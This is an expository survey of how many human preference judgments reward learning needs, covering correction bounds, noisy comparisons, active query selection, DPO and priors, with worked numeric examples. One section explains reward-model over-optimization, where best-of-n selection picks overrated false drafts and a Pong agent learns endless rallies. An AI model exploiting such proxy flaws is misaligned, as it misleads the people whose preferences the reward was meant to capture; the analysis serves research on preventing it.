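Developers usually can't design any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also study a learner that chooses from a fixed list. It greedily picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the response were the least helpful one possible. If the best possible strategy could rule out a certain volume of reward functions with n environments, the greedy learner comes within ε of that volume using about n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the volume at the start. In their tests on 10 × 10 mazes, one state had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Watching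 behavior in a single maze left at least one state's estimated reward off by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried.

### How often a person must correct an agent

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that works for the same person on many tasks. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car, but the agent must learn the person's standing preferences, such as not boxing in other cars. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn these preferences to within an error of ε from order log(1/ε) demonstrations, though each demonstration again shows a whole policy.

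Usually the agent can't choose its tasks, so in the more realistic version they arrive in any order, and the agent proposes a policy for each one. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates the best policy. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every set of weights still possible, and acts as if the weights at its center were correct. Each correction rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest.

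The new ellipsoid is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown weights. The true weights and those very close to them always remain inside, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of corrections is therefore at most:

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For ten weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 1,570 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d log(1/ε). In their construction, each task turns on one weight, and the task's known reward leaves the agent with an even chance of choosing wrongly. The agent makes about d/2 mistakes each time it halves the uncertainty in all the weights, for a total of roughly 33 in this example. The true worst case lies between the two figures.

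The bound limits the number of corrections, but the person still has to check every task. An agent that needs 33 corrections might receive them all in the first 50 tasks, or it might receive the last one after 10,000 successes, when an unfamiliar task depends on a weight it has never had to use. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent ever learns the reward function. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can handle it after one demonstration and learns nothing more.

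Asking the person for a whole policy is also demanding. Amin and colleagues describe a version where the person watches a single run and, on seeing a clearly bad action, shows what to do from that point on. A single run depends partly on luck, so the agent averages a batch of corrections before each update. This multiplies the bound by a factor of order 1/ε², which is 10,000 when the tolerance ε is 0.01.

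## Allowing for inconsistent answers

The last two counts assumed that the tenant always picks the better draft. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tenant picks the better draft only 73% of the time when the two drafts' rewards differ by 1.

### How much a noisy answer tells the learner

Entropy, which measured the uncertainty among candidates earlier, also measures how unpredictable a single answer is. If the tenant picks the better draft with probability p, then even someone who knows which draft is better faces this much uncertainty about the answer:

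h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, score each possible question by how unpredictable its answer is, minus the part that comes from the person's inconsistency. The unpredictability of an answer is at most one bit, so an answer carries at most 1 − h(p) bits. For p = 0.73, h(p) is 0.331 + 0.510 = 0.841, which leaves about 0.16 bits. The learner therefore needs at least about 6.3 answers per bit, and the minimum for ranking the tenant's 1,000 drafts by ten features rises from 153 answers to about 965.

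| Chance of picking the better draft | Bits per answer, at most | Minimum answers for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 153 |
| 95% | 0.71 | about 214 |
| 88% | 0.47 | about 325 |
| 73% | 0.16 | about 965 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 5,300 |
| 52.5% | 0.0018 | about 85,000 |

No finite number of noisy answers can rule out failure. The figure of 965 is for a learner that almost never fails, and allowing a 5% chance of failure lowers it only to about 914.

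When p is near ½, each answer gives about 2.9 × (p − ½)² bits of information, so halving the tenant's edge over a coin flip quadruples the number of answers needed. For an exact ranking, 965 is probably far too low, because many neighboring drafts are almost tied and comparisons between them belong near the bottom row of the table.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With 73% accuracy, the majority of 11 answers is wrong 5% of the time. If the learner needs 153 correct answers in a row, it has to ask each question 49 times, or about 7,500 questions in all, to keep the total risk of an error below 5%.

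A better method keeps every candidate and adjusts its probability after each answer, multiplying it by 0.73 if the candidate predicted the answer and by 0.27 if it didn't. Canal and colleagues tested this approach on 10,000 foods, which they arranged in four dimensions using people's judgments of similarity. They simulated people who each had an ideal food in mind and answered 80 questions. Even with random pairs, updating probabilities worked better than choosing pairs by Jamieson and Nowak's method and taking majority votes, and it worked better still when the pairs were chosen to be informative.

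### Errors that repetition does not remove

Asking the tenant the same question again helps only if each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, assume instead that a person who gets a question wrong will give the same wrong answer again, which they consider realistic for a human expert.

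Ranking 1,000 unrelated drafts requires a direct comparison of every pair that is adjacent in the true ranking. If 27% of those 999 answers are wrong and asking again doesn't change them, the learner can expect to put about 270 pairs in the wrong order. It can still get the ranking roughly right. Hopkins and colleagues use a sorting method by Braverman and Mossel that, with high probability, puts all n items within order log n places of their true positions. Their learner then relies only on comparisons between items that are far apart in the resulting ranking.

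Features make lasting errors less serious, because the same ten weights affect every pair. Even if the tenant always misjudges one pair, unrelated errors on other pairs can cancel out that error.

### The number of answers needed for accurate weights

Suppose the tenant compares the same two drafts n times, making fresh errors. The share of times they pick A varies around the true probability p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Near p, a small error in this share becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. The squared error in the gap is therefore about:

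1 / (n × p(1 − p))

This squared error is 4/n for evenly matched drafts and about 5/n when p is 73%. When the learner has to estimate d weights from the same answers, the average squared error over the judged pairs is about d times as large, so it is of order d/n. To halve the typical error, the learner needs four times as many answers.

For the tenant's ten features and closely matched drafts, reducing the typical error in the reward gap to 0.1 takes about 4,000 answers, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 16,000. For the 4,096 internal features of LLaMA 7B, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million answers.

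The counting argument shows why no method can do much better. In a set of candidate weights whose predicted reward gaps differ by about ε, the number of clearly different candidates can grow exponentially with d, so identifying one takes on the order of d bits. But changing a reward gap by ε changes the chance of each answer by at most ε/4, so each answer carries only on the order of ε² bits, and the learner needs on the order of d/ε² answers. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) credits the formal lower bound to Nihar Shah and colleagues (2016) and to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). It matches the upper bound up to a constant factor if reward gaps are bounded.

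Predicting choices takes many more comparisons for the same reason. If feature differences within random pairs of drafts follow a bell curve and typical reward gaps are about 1, choosing the better draft in 95% of pairs takes about 1,800 random comparisons, or two hours at four seconds each. Reaching 99% takes about 44,000, or 49 hours.

These results assume that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but developers often train the whole network that produces the features. For such models, the earlier upper bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that does shrink to zero, with an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Here d counts every adjustable parameter, and the comparisons must be informative about all of them.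 This requires at least d comparisons, so the guarantee is of little use for a network with billions of parameters.

### When only a few features matter

A person may care about only a few of the features. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best possible squared error falls from order d/n to order (k/n) log(d/k), even if the learner doesn't know which k matter. With 4,096 features of which ten matter, k log(d/k) is about 60, so the learner might need only about a seventieth as many answers, ignoring constant factors. For the tenant, with three important features out of ten, the number of answers needed falls by at most a factor of about three.

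The method that achieves this rate fits a separate model to every possible set of k features, and there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten from 4,096. A practical alternative fits one model with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Its squared error is of order (k/n) log d if the features in the data are sufficiently distinct. Otherwise, the squared error is only guaranteed to be of order √((k/n) log d), so halving the error could take 16 times as many answers.

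Yao and colleagues found that methods of this kind predicted preferences better than standard ones on language-model data. However, the reward function of a person who cares about only ten qualities may have more than ten nonzero weights, because a language model may spread a quality such as politeness across hundreds of its internal numbers.

### Choosing questions before seeing the answers

Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a comparison reveals about the weights. For a single feature, this amount is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature. A good comparison therefore uses drafts that differ greatly in the feature and has an answer that is hard to predict.

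These two aims can conflict. Suppose two drafts differ only in politeness, and each point of politeness adds 0.5 to the tenant's reward. A two-point difference then gives a reward gap of 1. The most informative difference is about 4.8 points. At that difference, the tenant picks the politer draft 92% of the time, and each answer gives as much information as 2.2 answers about the two-point difference. With several features, the learner can often avoid the conflict by pairing a much politer draft with a much shorter one, so that the large differences nearly cancel in reward.

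*Optimal experimental design* extends this to a whole set of questions. The learner calculates how uncertain the weights would be after each possible mix of questions and picks the best mix. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any single prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, for ordinary linear measurements, the same mix achieves both.

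*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues) extends the theorem to questions that ask a person to rank a list of options. It shows that an optimal mix needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions. For the tenant's ten features, that is 55 of the 499,500 pairs, though the tenant would have to answer many of them repeatedly. The design does not depend on the answers, so a developer can plan it in advance.

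Such a design helps most when some features are rare. If only one of the tenant's 1,000 drafts mentions a deadline, one random pair in 500 includes that draft. After 1,000 random questions, the learner has about two answers involving deadlines.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their design with random selection and several other methods. On 2,000 questions from a public Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 judgments to match the next-best methods' results with 1,000. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, another public dataset, it needed 150 rankings instead of 500, and on artificial data it needed 60 instead of 100. A program simulated all these judgments and rankings using the same formula that the learner assumed, so the savings with real people could be smaller.

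Liu and colleagues point out that developers can also choose whom to ask. If one person's choices follow the reward twice as closely as another's, each of their answers about a near-tie provides as much information as four of the other person's. Here, "twice as closely" means that the effective gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is doubled.

### Concentrating on near-ties

Standard designs keep asking about a pair as long as its reward gap is uncertain, even if the better option is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, aim only to predict the better option in every pair in a given collection. For this aim, a pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of error of 2 is settled, but one with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 is not, because either option could still be better.

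Their design compares the uncertainty about each pair with its distance from a tie. It looks for the mix of questions that makes the worst such ratio as small as possible:

ρ* = min over mixes of questions, max over pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

The variance here is per answer. Because the true gaps are unknown, the learner works in rounds. In each round it estimates the weights, drops clearly settled pairs, and plans new questions for the rest. Zhao and Jun also give a simpler version, in which the learner always asks about the pair for which the margin of error minus the estimated gap is largest.

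Suppose ten pairs each test a different feature, and nine have a reward gap of 1 while the tenth has a gap of ε. A G-optimal method spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs until it settles the tenth, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. Zhao and Jun's simpler version drops the nine easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

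They prove that the version with rounds predicts every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of answers that grows in proportion to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and some additional terms. They also prove a lower bound, based on the fact that the answers must provide enough evidence against every set of weights that would reverse at least one pair. To settle a single pair with a 5% chance of failure, a method that doesn't know the gap in advance needs an average of at least 19 answers if the gap is 1, and at least about 1,700 if it is 0.1. When reward gaps are bounded, the lower bound is also proportional to ρ*, so the version with rounds is close to optimal if near-ties account for most of the answers it needs.

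The additional terms can be very large. For the tenant's 499,500 pairs, with reward gaps of up to 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the first stage alone gives about 30 million answers. The guarantee also requires the learner to ask all its chosen questions again at the end and get fresh answers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler version on Anthropic's public preference data, using features from the language model Gemma 2. They chose comparisons in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. They also used the resulting reward models to choose among eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models generally rated their method's choices higher, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Each pair in the dataset has one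 fixed answer, so these tests do not show what happens when people answer the same question again.

In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties, described by 15 features, they tried a practical form of the version with rounds. It settled more pairs than any alternative, with both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Always asking about the pair closest to a tie did much worse than the other methods, because the near-ties all tested nearly the same combination of features and the answers gave little information about the rest.

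The design already allows for people being least reliable on near-ties, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but problems arise if people depart from the formula. Suppose the tenant slightly favors the draft on the left, as if it had an extra 0.1 of reward. With a reward gap of 1, this bias changes the chance of choosing the better draft from 73% to 71% or 75%, depending on which side that draft is on. With a gap of 0.05, the bias can reverse which draft the tenant usually picks. A method that seeks out near-ties collects more comparisons where this can happen than random selection would, so the developer should at least randomize the order of the drafts.

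Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions, not just find the best option. But since mistakes on near-ties do little harm, a developer on a limited budget could reasonably leave the closest pairs undecided.

### When choosing questions still gives large savings

When answers are perfectly consistent, choosing which questions to ask can reduce the number of judgments needed from order d/ε to order d log(1/ε), where ε is the share of pairs the learner gets wrong. Whether inconsistent answers allow a similar saving depends on how the rate of errors in the answers changes as the two options in a pair get closer to a tie.

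Under *Massart noise*, every answer, however close the options, is right with probability at least ½ + λ for some fixed λ above zero. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of feature distributions, a learner using both comparisons and yes-or-no judgments then needs a number of answers that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). However, their bound includes a factor of 1/λ¹⁰, which is about 2.4 million when answers are right 73% of the time.

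Under *Tsybakov noise*, which includes Bradley–Terry errors, accuracy falls toward 50% as the options approach a tie. Hopkins and colleagues prove that under this noise, even a learner that chooses its questions needs at least order 1/ε answers. The logarithmic saving can return if every item lies more than a fixed distance from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. But their upper bound on the number of answers, for errors like those in the Bradley–Terry formula, grows with the fourteenth power of 1 divided by that distance.

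The information formula suggests an even stricter limit for the tenant. Whichever question the learner picks, the answer's information about a weight is at most a quarter of the squared feature difference. If the features have limited ranges, the squared error in the weights can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/n, so the choice of questions changes only the constant factor.

| Reliability of answers | Growth with chosen questions | Growth with random questions |
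|---|---|---|
| Always right | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| At least 73% right on every pair | A power of log(1/ε) | At least 1/ε |
| Close to 50% near ties, as in Bradley–Terry | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

The table leaves out the number of features, and the first two rows assume a well-behaved distribution of items.

The constant factor can still matter, depending on the size of typical reward gaps. If they are about 1, asking only about exact ties raises the average p(1 − p) by about a fifth, from 0.207 to 0.25. Larger savings in that case have to come from pairs with bigger feature differences, or from features that random questions rarely test. If typical gaps were ten times as large, most random questions would have obvious answers, and one near-tie would provide about as much information as six random questions.

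### Warning signs

Several checks can show whether a claimed saving depends on unrealistically consistent answers:

- Ask some questions twice, far enough apart that people are unlikely to remember their first answer. Someone who is right 73% of the time, with fresh errors, contradicts themselves on 39% of repeats. A hundred repeats measure this rate only to within about ten percentage points, which leaves any accuracy from 57% to 82% plausible.
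- Compare the number of answers needed at two tolerances. If halving the share of wrong predictions adds a roughly fixed number of answers, the saving is logarithmic. If it quadruples the number, the method is paying the usual price of noise.
- Look at the whole learning curve. In Zhao and Jun's tests on Anthropic's data, D-optimal design did well early on but then improved slowly, while asking about the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. A comparison at a single budget could favor either one.
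- Find out where the answers came from. A simulation that generates errors from the learner's own formula can't reveal what happens when people's errors follow a different pattern.

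## From an accurate reward model to the intended behavior

A reward model can predict almost every judgment correctly and still lead to bad behavior. Suppose five of the tenant's 1,000 drafts falsely tell the landlord that a lawsuit has begun, and the tenant would never send them. The reward model ranks the other 995 drafts perfectly but puts these five at the top, because its training comparisons hardly ever included one. It is wrong on the 5 × 995 = 4,975 pairs that contain one false draft and one honest one, or 1% of all pairs. In a test on 200 random pairs, it would make about two mistakes, even though the draft it scores highest is false.

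*Coverage* is how well the judged outputs represent those that the final policy will produce. One measure is C, the largest ratio between how often the policy writes a draft and how often that draft appears among the judged ones. The share of badly scored drafts in the policy's output is at most C times the share among the judged drafts. An assistant that always sends the top-scoring draft of 1,000 sends it 1,000 times as often as random selection would. With C at 1,000, a 0.5% share of badly scored drafts among those judged gives an upper bound of 500%, which guarantees nothing.

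The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy helps only if it is strong. Under it, the best policy multiplies each draft's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, where β is the penalty's strength. If the honest drafts all score the same and the false ones score 0.2 higher, the assistant writes a false draft 3.6% of the time when β is 0.1, but 99% of the time when β is 0.02. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) notes that Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with a β of about 0.01 to 0.02.

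### Over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the person's actual reward falls. The simplest way to optimize is to write several drafts and send the one with the highest score. In the table, the rewards of honest drafts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a false draft has a reward of −5. The reward model scores every draft correctly except the ones it overrates.

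| Drafts to pick from | Average reward if the model overrates 0.5% of drafts | If it overrates 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | −4.9 | 0.0 |

Having the reward model pick from more drafts improves the result at first, but with enough drafts it will almost certainly pick one it overrates. If further human judgments correct the scores of nine-tenths of the overrated drafts, the best number of drafts rises from about 15 to about 100, but the result still gets worse beyond that.

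Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. This let them look up the "true" reward of any reply. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons improved the optimized replies and reduced over-optimization. The threshold may well differ for real people, who are less consistent and harder to imitate.

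Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem in the video game Pong when they collected all the human judgments at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new judgments as the policy changes reduces this risk. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach and uses earlier comparisons to estimate how uncertain each reward gap still is.

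### Collecting varied behavior before asking

Another option is to make sure of coverage before asking anyone anything. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for systems that act over several steps:

1. Explore the environment without any human feedback, and learn to predict what each action leads to.
2. Find the two policies whose expected feature totals differ most in ways that the pairs chosen so far do not cover. Add them to the list and repeat.
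3. Run each pair of policies once, and ask a person which of the two resulting episodes is better.
4. Fit the reward weights to the answers, and compute the best policy for those weights.

The person answers all the questions in one batch, so nobody has to wait while the system trains. The same episodes can be reused for someone with different preferences, but that person has to make their own judgments.

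Zhan and colleagues prove that the final policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible, with high probability, if the number of judgments is of order:

κ²d²/ε²

Here d is the number of features, and κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided question possible, where p is the probability of one of the answers. The formula leaves out episode length and some smaller factors.

This count doesn't include learning the environment's dynamics (the rules for what follows each action), because the system does that without human help. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues requires a judgment every time the system explores, which adds a term of S²Ad/ε² to the count for S states and A actions. With 100 states, four actions, ten features and rewards that span a range of 1, the extra term is 400,000/ε², while κ²d²/ε² is about 2,600/ε². Exploring without asking for judgments therefore cuts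 the bound by a factor of about 150, though the system still has to explore. For ε = 0.1, the remaining bound is about 260,000 judgments, ignoring constant factors.

The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If every combination of state and action has its own reward instead, d is 400 in this example, and the count again depends on the size of the environment. The result also assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the system can explore freely enough to predict the environment accurately, which is easier in a simulator than with a physical robot. The full bound grows with the fifth power of episode length.

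The second step of the method also poses a computational problem. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that searching for the most informative pair of policies is intractable even in environments with finitely many states. The theorem shows how few judgments would be enough, but doesn't give a practical way to choose them.

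### Asking only when uncertain

An assistant that is already in use can need fewer human judgments if it asks for them only when it is uncertain how to reply. It then has to balance the number of questions it asks against the reward it loses by sending poor replies while it learns. Researchers call the total reward lost *regret*, which is related to but different from the regret of a single clip.

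In a method by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, the learner keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far reasonably well. When a request arrives, it works out the best reply under each of these functions. If they all pick the same reply, the learner sends it without asking. Otherwise it asks the person to compare two of the candidates. Over T requests, the bounds are:

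- Reward lost: of order min(√T, d/Δ)
- Questions asked: of order min(T, d²/Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best reply and any other, over all requests, and d is the *eluder dimension*, the length of the longest list of questions in which each answer could still surprise a learner that knew the earlier answers. For a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the learner asks roughly 10,000 questions, however many requests it handles. With Δ = 0.01, it may ask a million.

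These formulas leave out a factor in the full bound on questions, the cube of the number of possible replies. Ten possible replies multiply the bound by 1,000, and a language model can write far more than ten. The gap is also a problem, because some requests will inevitably have two replies that are almost equally good. Sekhari and colleagues therefore give another version of the bound that depends on how many requests have small gaps.

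They also extend the method to tasks with several steps, where the bounds grow in proportion to the number of steps. The person compares two actions by how well things would go if the person took over afterward. A system trained this way can outperform the person, who may recognize a better action without being able to come up with it.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use a test that is easier to compute. Their system draws pairs of reward functions at random from those that are still plausible and checks how much they disagree about the gap between two episodes. It asks the person only if the average disagreement is above a threshold. A lower threshold means more questions and less lost reward. If a is a number from 0 to ½ that sets the threshold, the reward lost over T episodes is of order T^(1−a), and the number of questions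 is of order T^(2a). For a million episodes, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

| a | Total reward lost | Lost per episode | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 32,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the average loss per episode to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² questions, as in the method of Zhan and colleagues. Sekhari and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this trade-off in general. It may be possible to reduce the other factors. In Wu and Sun's bound, the number of questions grows with the fourth power of the number of features, so ten features contribute a factor of 10,000.

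### A test on a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) gives bounds that no longer depend on the number of possible replies. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, its method loses reward of order d²/Δ and uses on the order of d²/Δ² human judgments. Setting the method's threshold requires knowing Δ in advance or trying several values.

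They also built a practical version for language models, which their theory doesn't cover. It uses direct preference optimization, a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The model trains on its own prediction when it predicts a large reward gap between two replies, and on a human label when the predicted gap is small.

Ji and colleagues tried this on a version of Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. They then averaged its scores on six standard tests:

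| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on comparisons | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected questions and the model's own predictions | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected questions only | 38,000 | 58.46 |

The method beat ordinary training with about half the labels, but the table provides little evidence that the choice of questions helped. Ordinary training also needed only a little over half the labels to get within 0.06 points of its final score. Selecting questions on its own did slightly worse than the same kind of training stopped early, so the gain seems to come from training the model on its own predictions.

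The gain is also uneven, since the method did worse than ordinary training on three of the six tests. Its lead depends on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, it averaged 61.7 against 62.0 for ordinary training. When Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the model used only 16,000 labels, its score on a school mathematics test fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before any training on comparisons. A model that trains on its own confident predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

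The six tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than whether people like the replies. Ji and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Zephyr's original developers used GPT-4's ratings for this step, so the labels may well have come from a model. Even if the reported saving of half is accurate, it is modest compared with the thousandfold saving claimed in a Google DeepMind study of exploration.

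### Why large reward gaps are costly

The factor κ in these bounds grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If the largest possible gap is R, then:

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

κ is about 5 for a range of 1, 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10. Zhan and colleagues' bound contains κ², so increasing the range from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 19 million.

The reason, as in Drago and colleagues' bound, is that lopsided comparisons give little information about reward gaps. Suppose drafts X, Y and Z have rewards of 8, 7 and 0. The tenant prefers X to Z 99.97% of the time and Y to Z 99.91% of the time. If X and Y are each compared with Z 10,000 times, X loses about three times and Y about nine times, so it takes thousands of answers to learn this way that X is better than Y. Comparing X with Y directly takes far fewer answers, since the tenant picks X 73% of the time.

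Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by having people compare single actions instead of whole episodes. An episode of ten steps may have a reward range of 10, but if one bad action never lowers the episode's reward by more than 2, κ falls from about 22,000 to about 10. People then have to judge each action by its long-run consequences, assuming every later action is the best possible, which may be hard.

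*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs a number of judgments that grows only as a power of the reward range. The method compares new replies with those of a fixed opponent, which it replaces at regular intervals with the latest trained policy. As the opponent improves, the reward gaps between the compared replies shrink and the judgments become informative again. The method also favors policies that might win more comparisons against the opponent, while earlier methods favored policies that might earn a high reward.

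The proof uses the fact that when a reply is at most 1 point better than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best reply is at most 20R times the difference between its chance of beating the opponent and the best reply's chance, where R is the range of rewards. When R is 10, this factor is 200, compared with about 22,000 in the older argument. Chen and colleagues also report that their method needed fewer samples than the alternatives in experiments with language models.

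Li and Yan prove that some earlier methods can need exponentially many human judgments, so the exponential bound is not just a weakness in the proofs. These methods explore *optimistically*, meaning they treat uncertain replies as if they were as good as the evidence allows. In one example, reply A has a reward of 1, and replies B and C have rewards of 0. The method measures uncertainty relative to a fixed mixture of replies that is mostly A. If its first comparison doesn't include A, the evidence still allows B and C to be far better than A, so the method keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about A.

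There is at least a 16% chance that this continues for e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the method allows for and β is again the strength of the penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds when r/β is 10, and about 240 million when it is 20. Always comparing new replies with the original policy's replies doesn't solve the problem. If the original policy nearly always writes something terrible, every decent reply wins, so the comparisons don't show which one is best.

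To fix this, Li and Yan compare a reply from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and also measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. The reward lost over T rounds is then of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and grows only polynomially with the reward range. When β is very small, the order is close to √T. When β = 1, it is T^(2/3), which is worse in the long run than the √T of earlier methods but avoids their exponential factor. Li and Yan have proved this only for a fixed set of replies to a single request.

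Wu and Sun also pair the latest policy with the one before it, partly because two episodes from the same well-trained policy are often nearly identical. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do the same in a method that can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their bound for reaching an average loss of ε is on the order of κd³/ε² judgments. For ten features and a reward range of 5, that is about 150,000/ε², compared with 2.3 million/ε² from Zhan and colleagues' formula. The bound still grows exponentially with the reward range, but κ is no longer squared.

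### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization uses the policy itself as the reward model. It treats a reply's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing the reply and the original model's, plus a constant that depends only on the request. Training adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the comparisons.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches on a fixed set of n comparisons. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of d_R features and that the policy has d_P adjustable weights. Leaving out the effect of the penalty, the reward lost is of order:

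- √(d_R/n) with a separate reward model
- d_P/(βn) with direct preference optimization

The second formula falls faster as n grows, but β can't be chosen freely. A large β keeps the policy close to the original model, even where the person wants something else, and a small β makes the formula itself large. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives a loss of the same order. Both approaches then follow the d/n rate for squared error, but d counts the reward's features in one and the policy's weights in the other.

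If the tenant's reward depends on ten features but the policy needs 1,000 weights, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes on the order of 1,000 comparisons with a reward model and 100,000 without one. For single replies, the two methods may need similar numbers of comparisons. Nika and colleagues expect a larger difference in tasks with many steps, where a simple goal can require complicated behavior.

The comparison changes if no weighted sum of the features matches what the person wants. The reward model then has an error that more judgments can't remove. Direct preference optimization can reduce this error by lowering β as the number of judgments grows, if its policy class contains a policy close to the best one.

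Poor coverage raises both bounds. If only one in 500 judged pairs contains one output that mentions a deadline and one that doesn't, the bound on the reward model's loss is about 22 times as high as if every pair did, and making up the difference takes 500 times as many comparisons. When no more judgments are available, a developer can score each output at the low end of its plausible range, so that the policy avoids outputs that nobody has judged. Nika and colleagues note that scoring this way helps in methods that simply maximize reward, but neither approach they compare includes it.

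## How a pretrained model's knowledge lowers the count

Most of the bounds so far grow with the number of unknowns, d. For a language model with 7 billion adjustable weights and a tolerance ε of 0.1, a count of order d/ε² comes to 700 billion judgments. Yet developers change the behavior of such models with far less data. *LIMA* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave competitive replies to a wide range of prompts. Google reports training a model to spot unsafe ads with a few hundred expert labels.

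The number of human judgments needed depends mainly on how far the intended behavior is from the model's existing tendencies. Pretraining on huge amounts of text makes some behaviors far more likely than others before anyone judges anything. If the tenant's assistant already tends to write short, polite messages, people only need to judge what this tenant would change. The number of weights indicates how many behaviors training could produce, but not how hard it is to pick out the intended one.

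### A bound that uses prior knowledge

A *prior* gives each candidate behavior a weight before any judgments come in, and the weights add up to at most 1. Suppose the intended behavior has weight 2^(−k), so that an efficient code would use about k bits for it. The learner gets m random labels without errors, and picks the candidate with the largest weight among those that fit them all. The bound follows in four steps:

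1. If a candidate is wrong in more than a share ε of cases, the chance that it fits all m labels is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. With N equally weighted candidates, the chance that any bad one fits all the labels is therefore less than N × e^(−εm).
3. With unequal weights, the learner can divide the failure probability δ in proportion to them, so that a bad candidate with weight P may survive with probability at most δP. These chances add up to at most δ.
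4. The intended behavior fits every label, so the candidate the learner picks has a weight of at least 2^(−k). Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−k) gives the number of labels that is enough:

m = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the argument with equal weights and links it to Occam's razor, because every member of a small class has a short description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the version with unequal weights.

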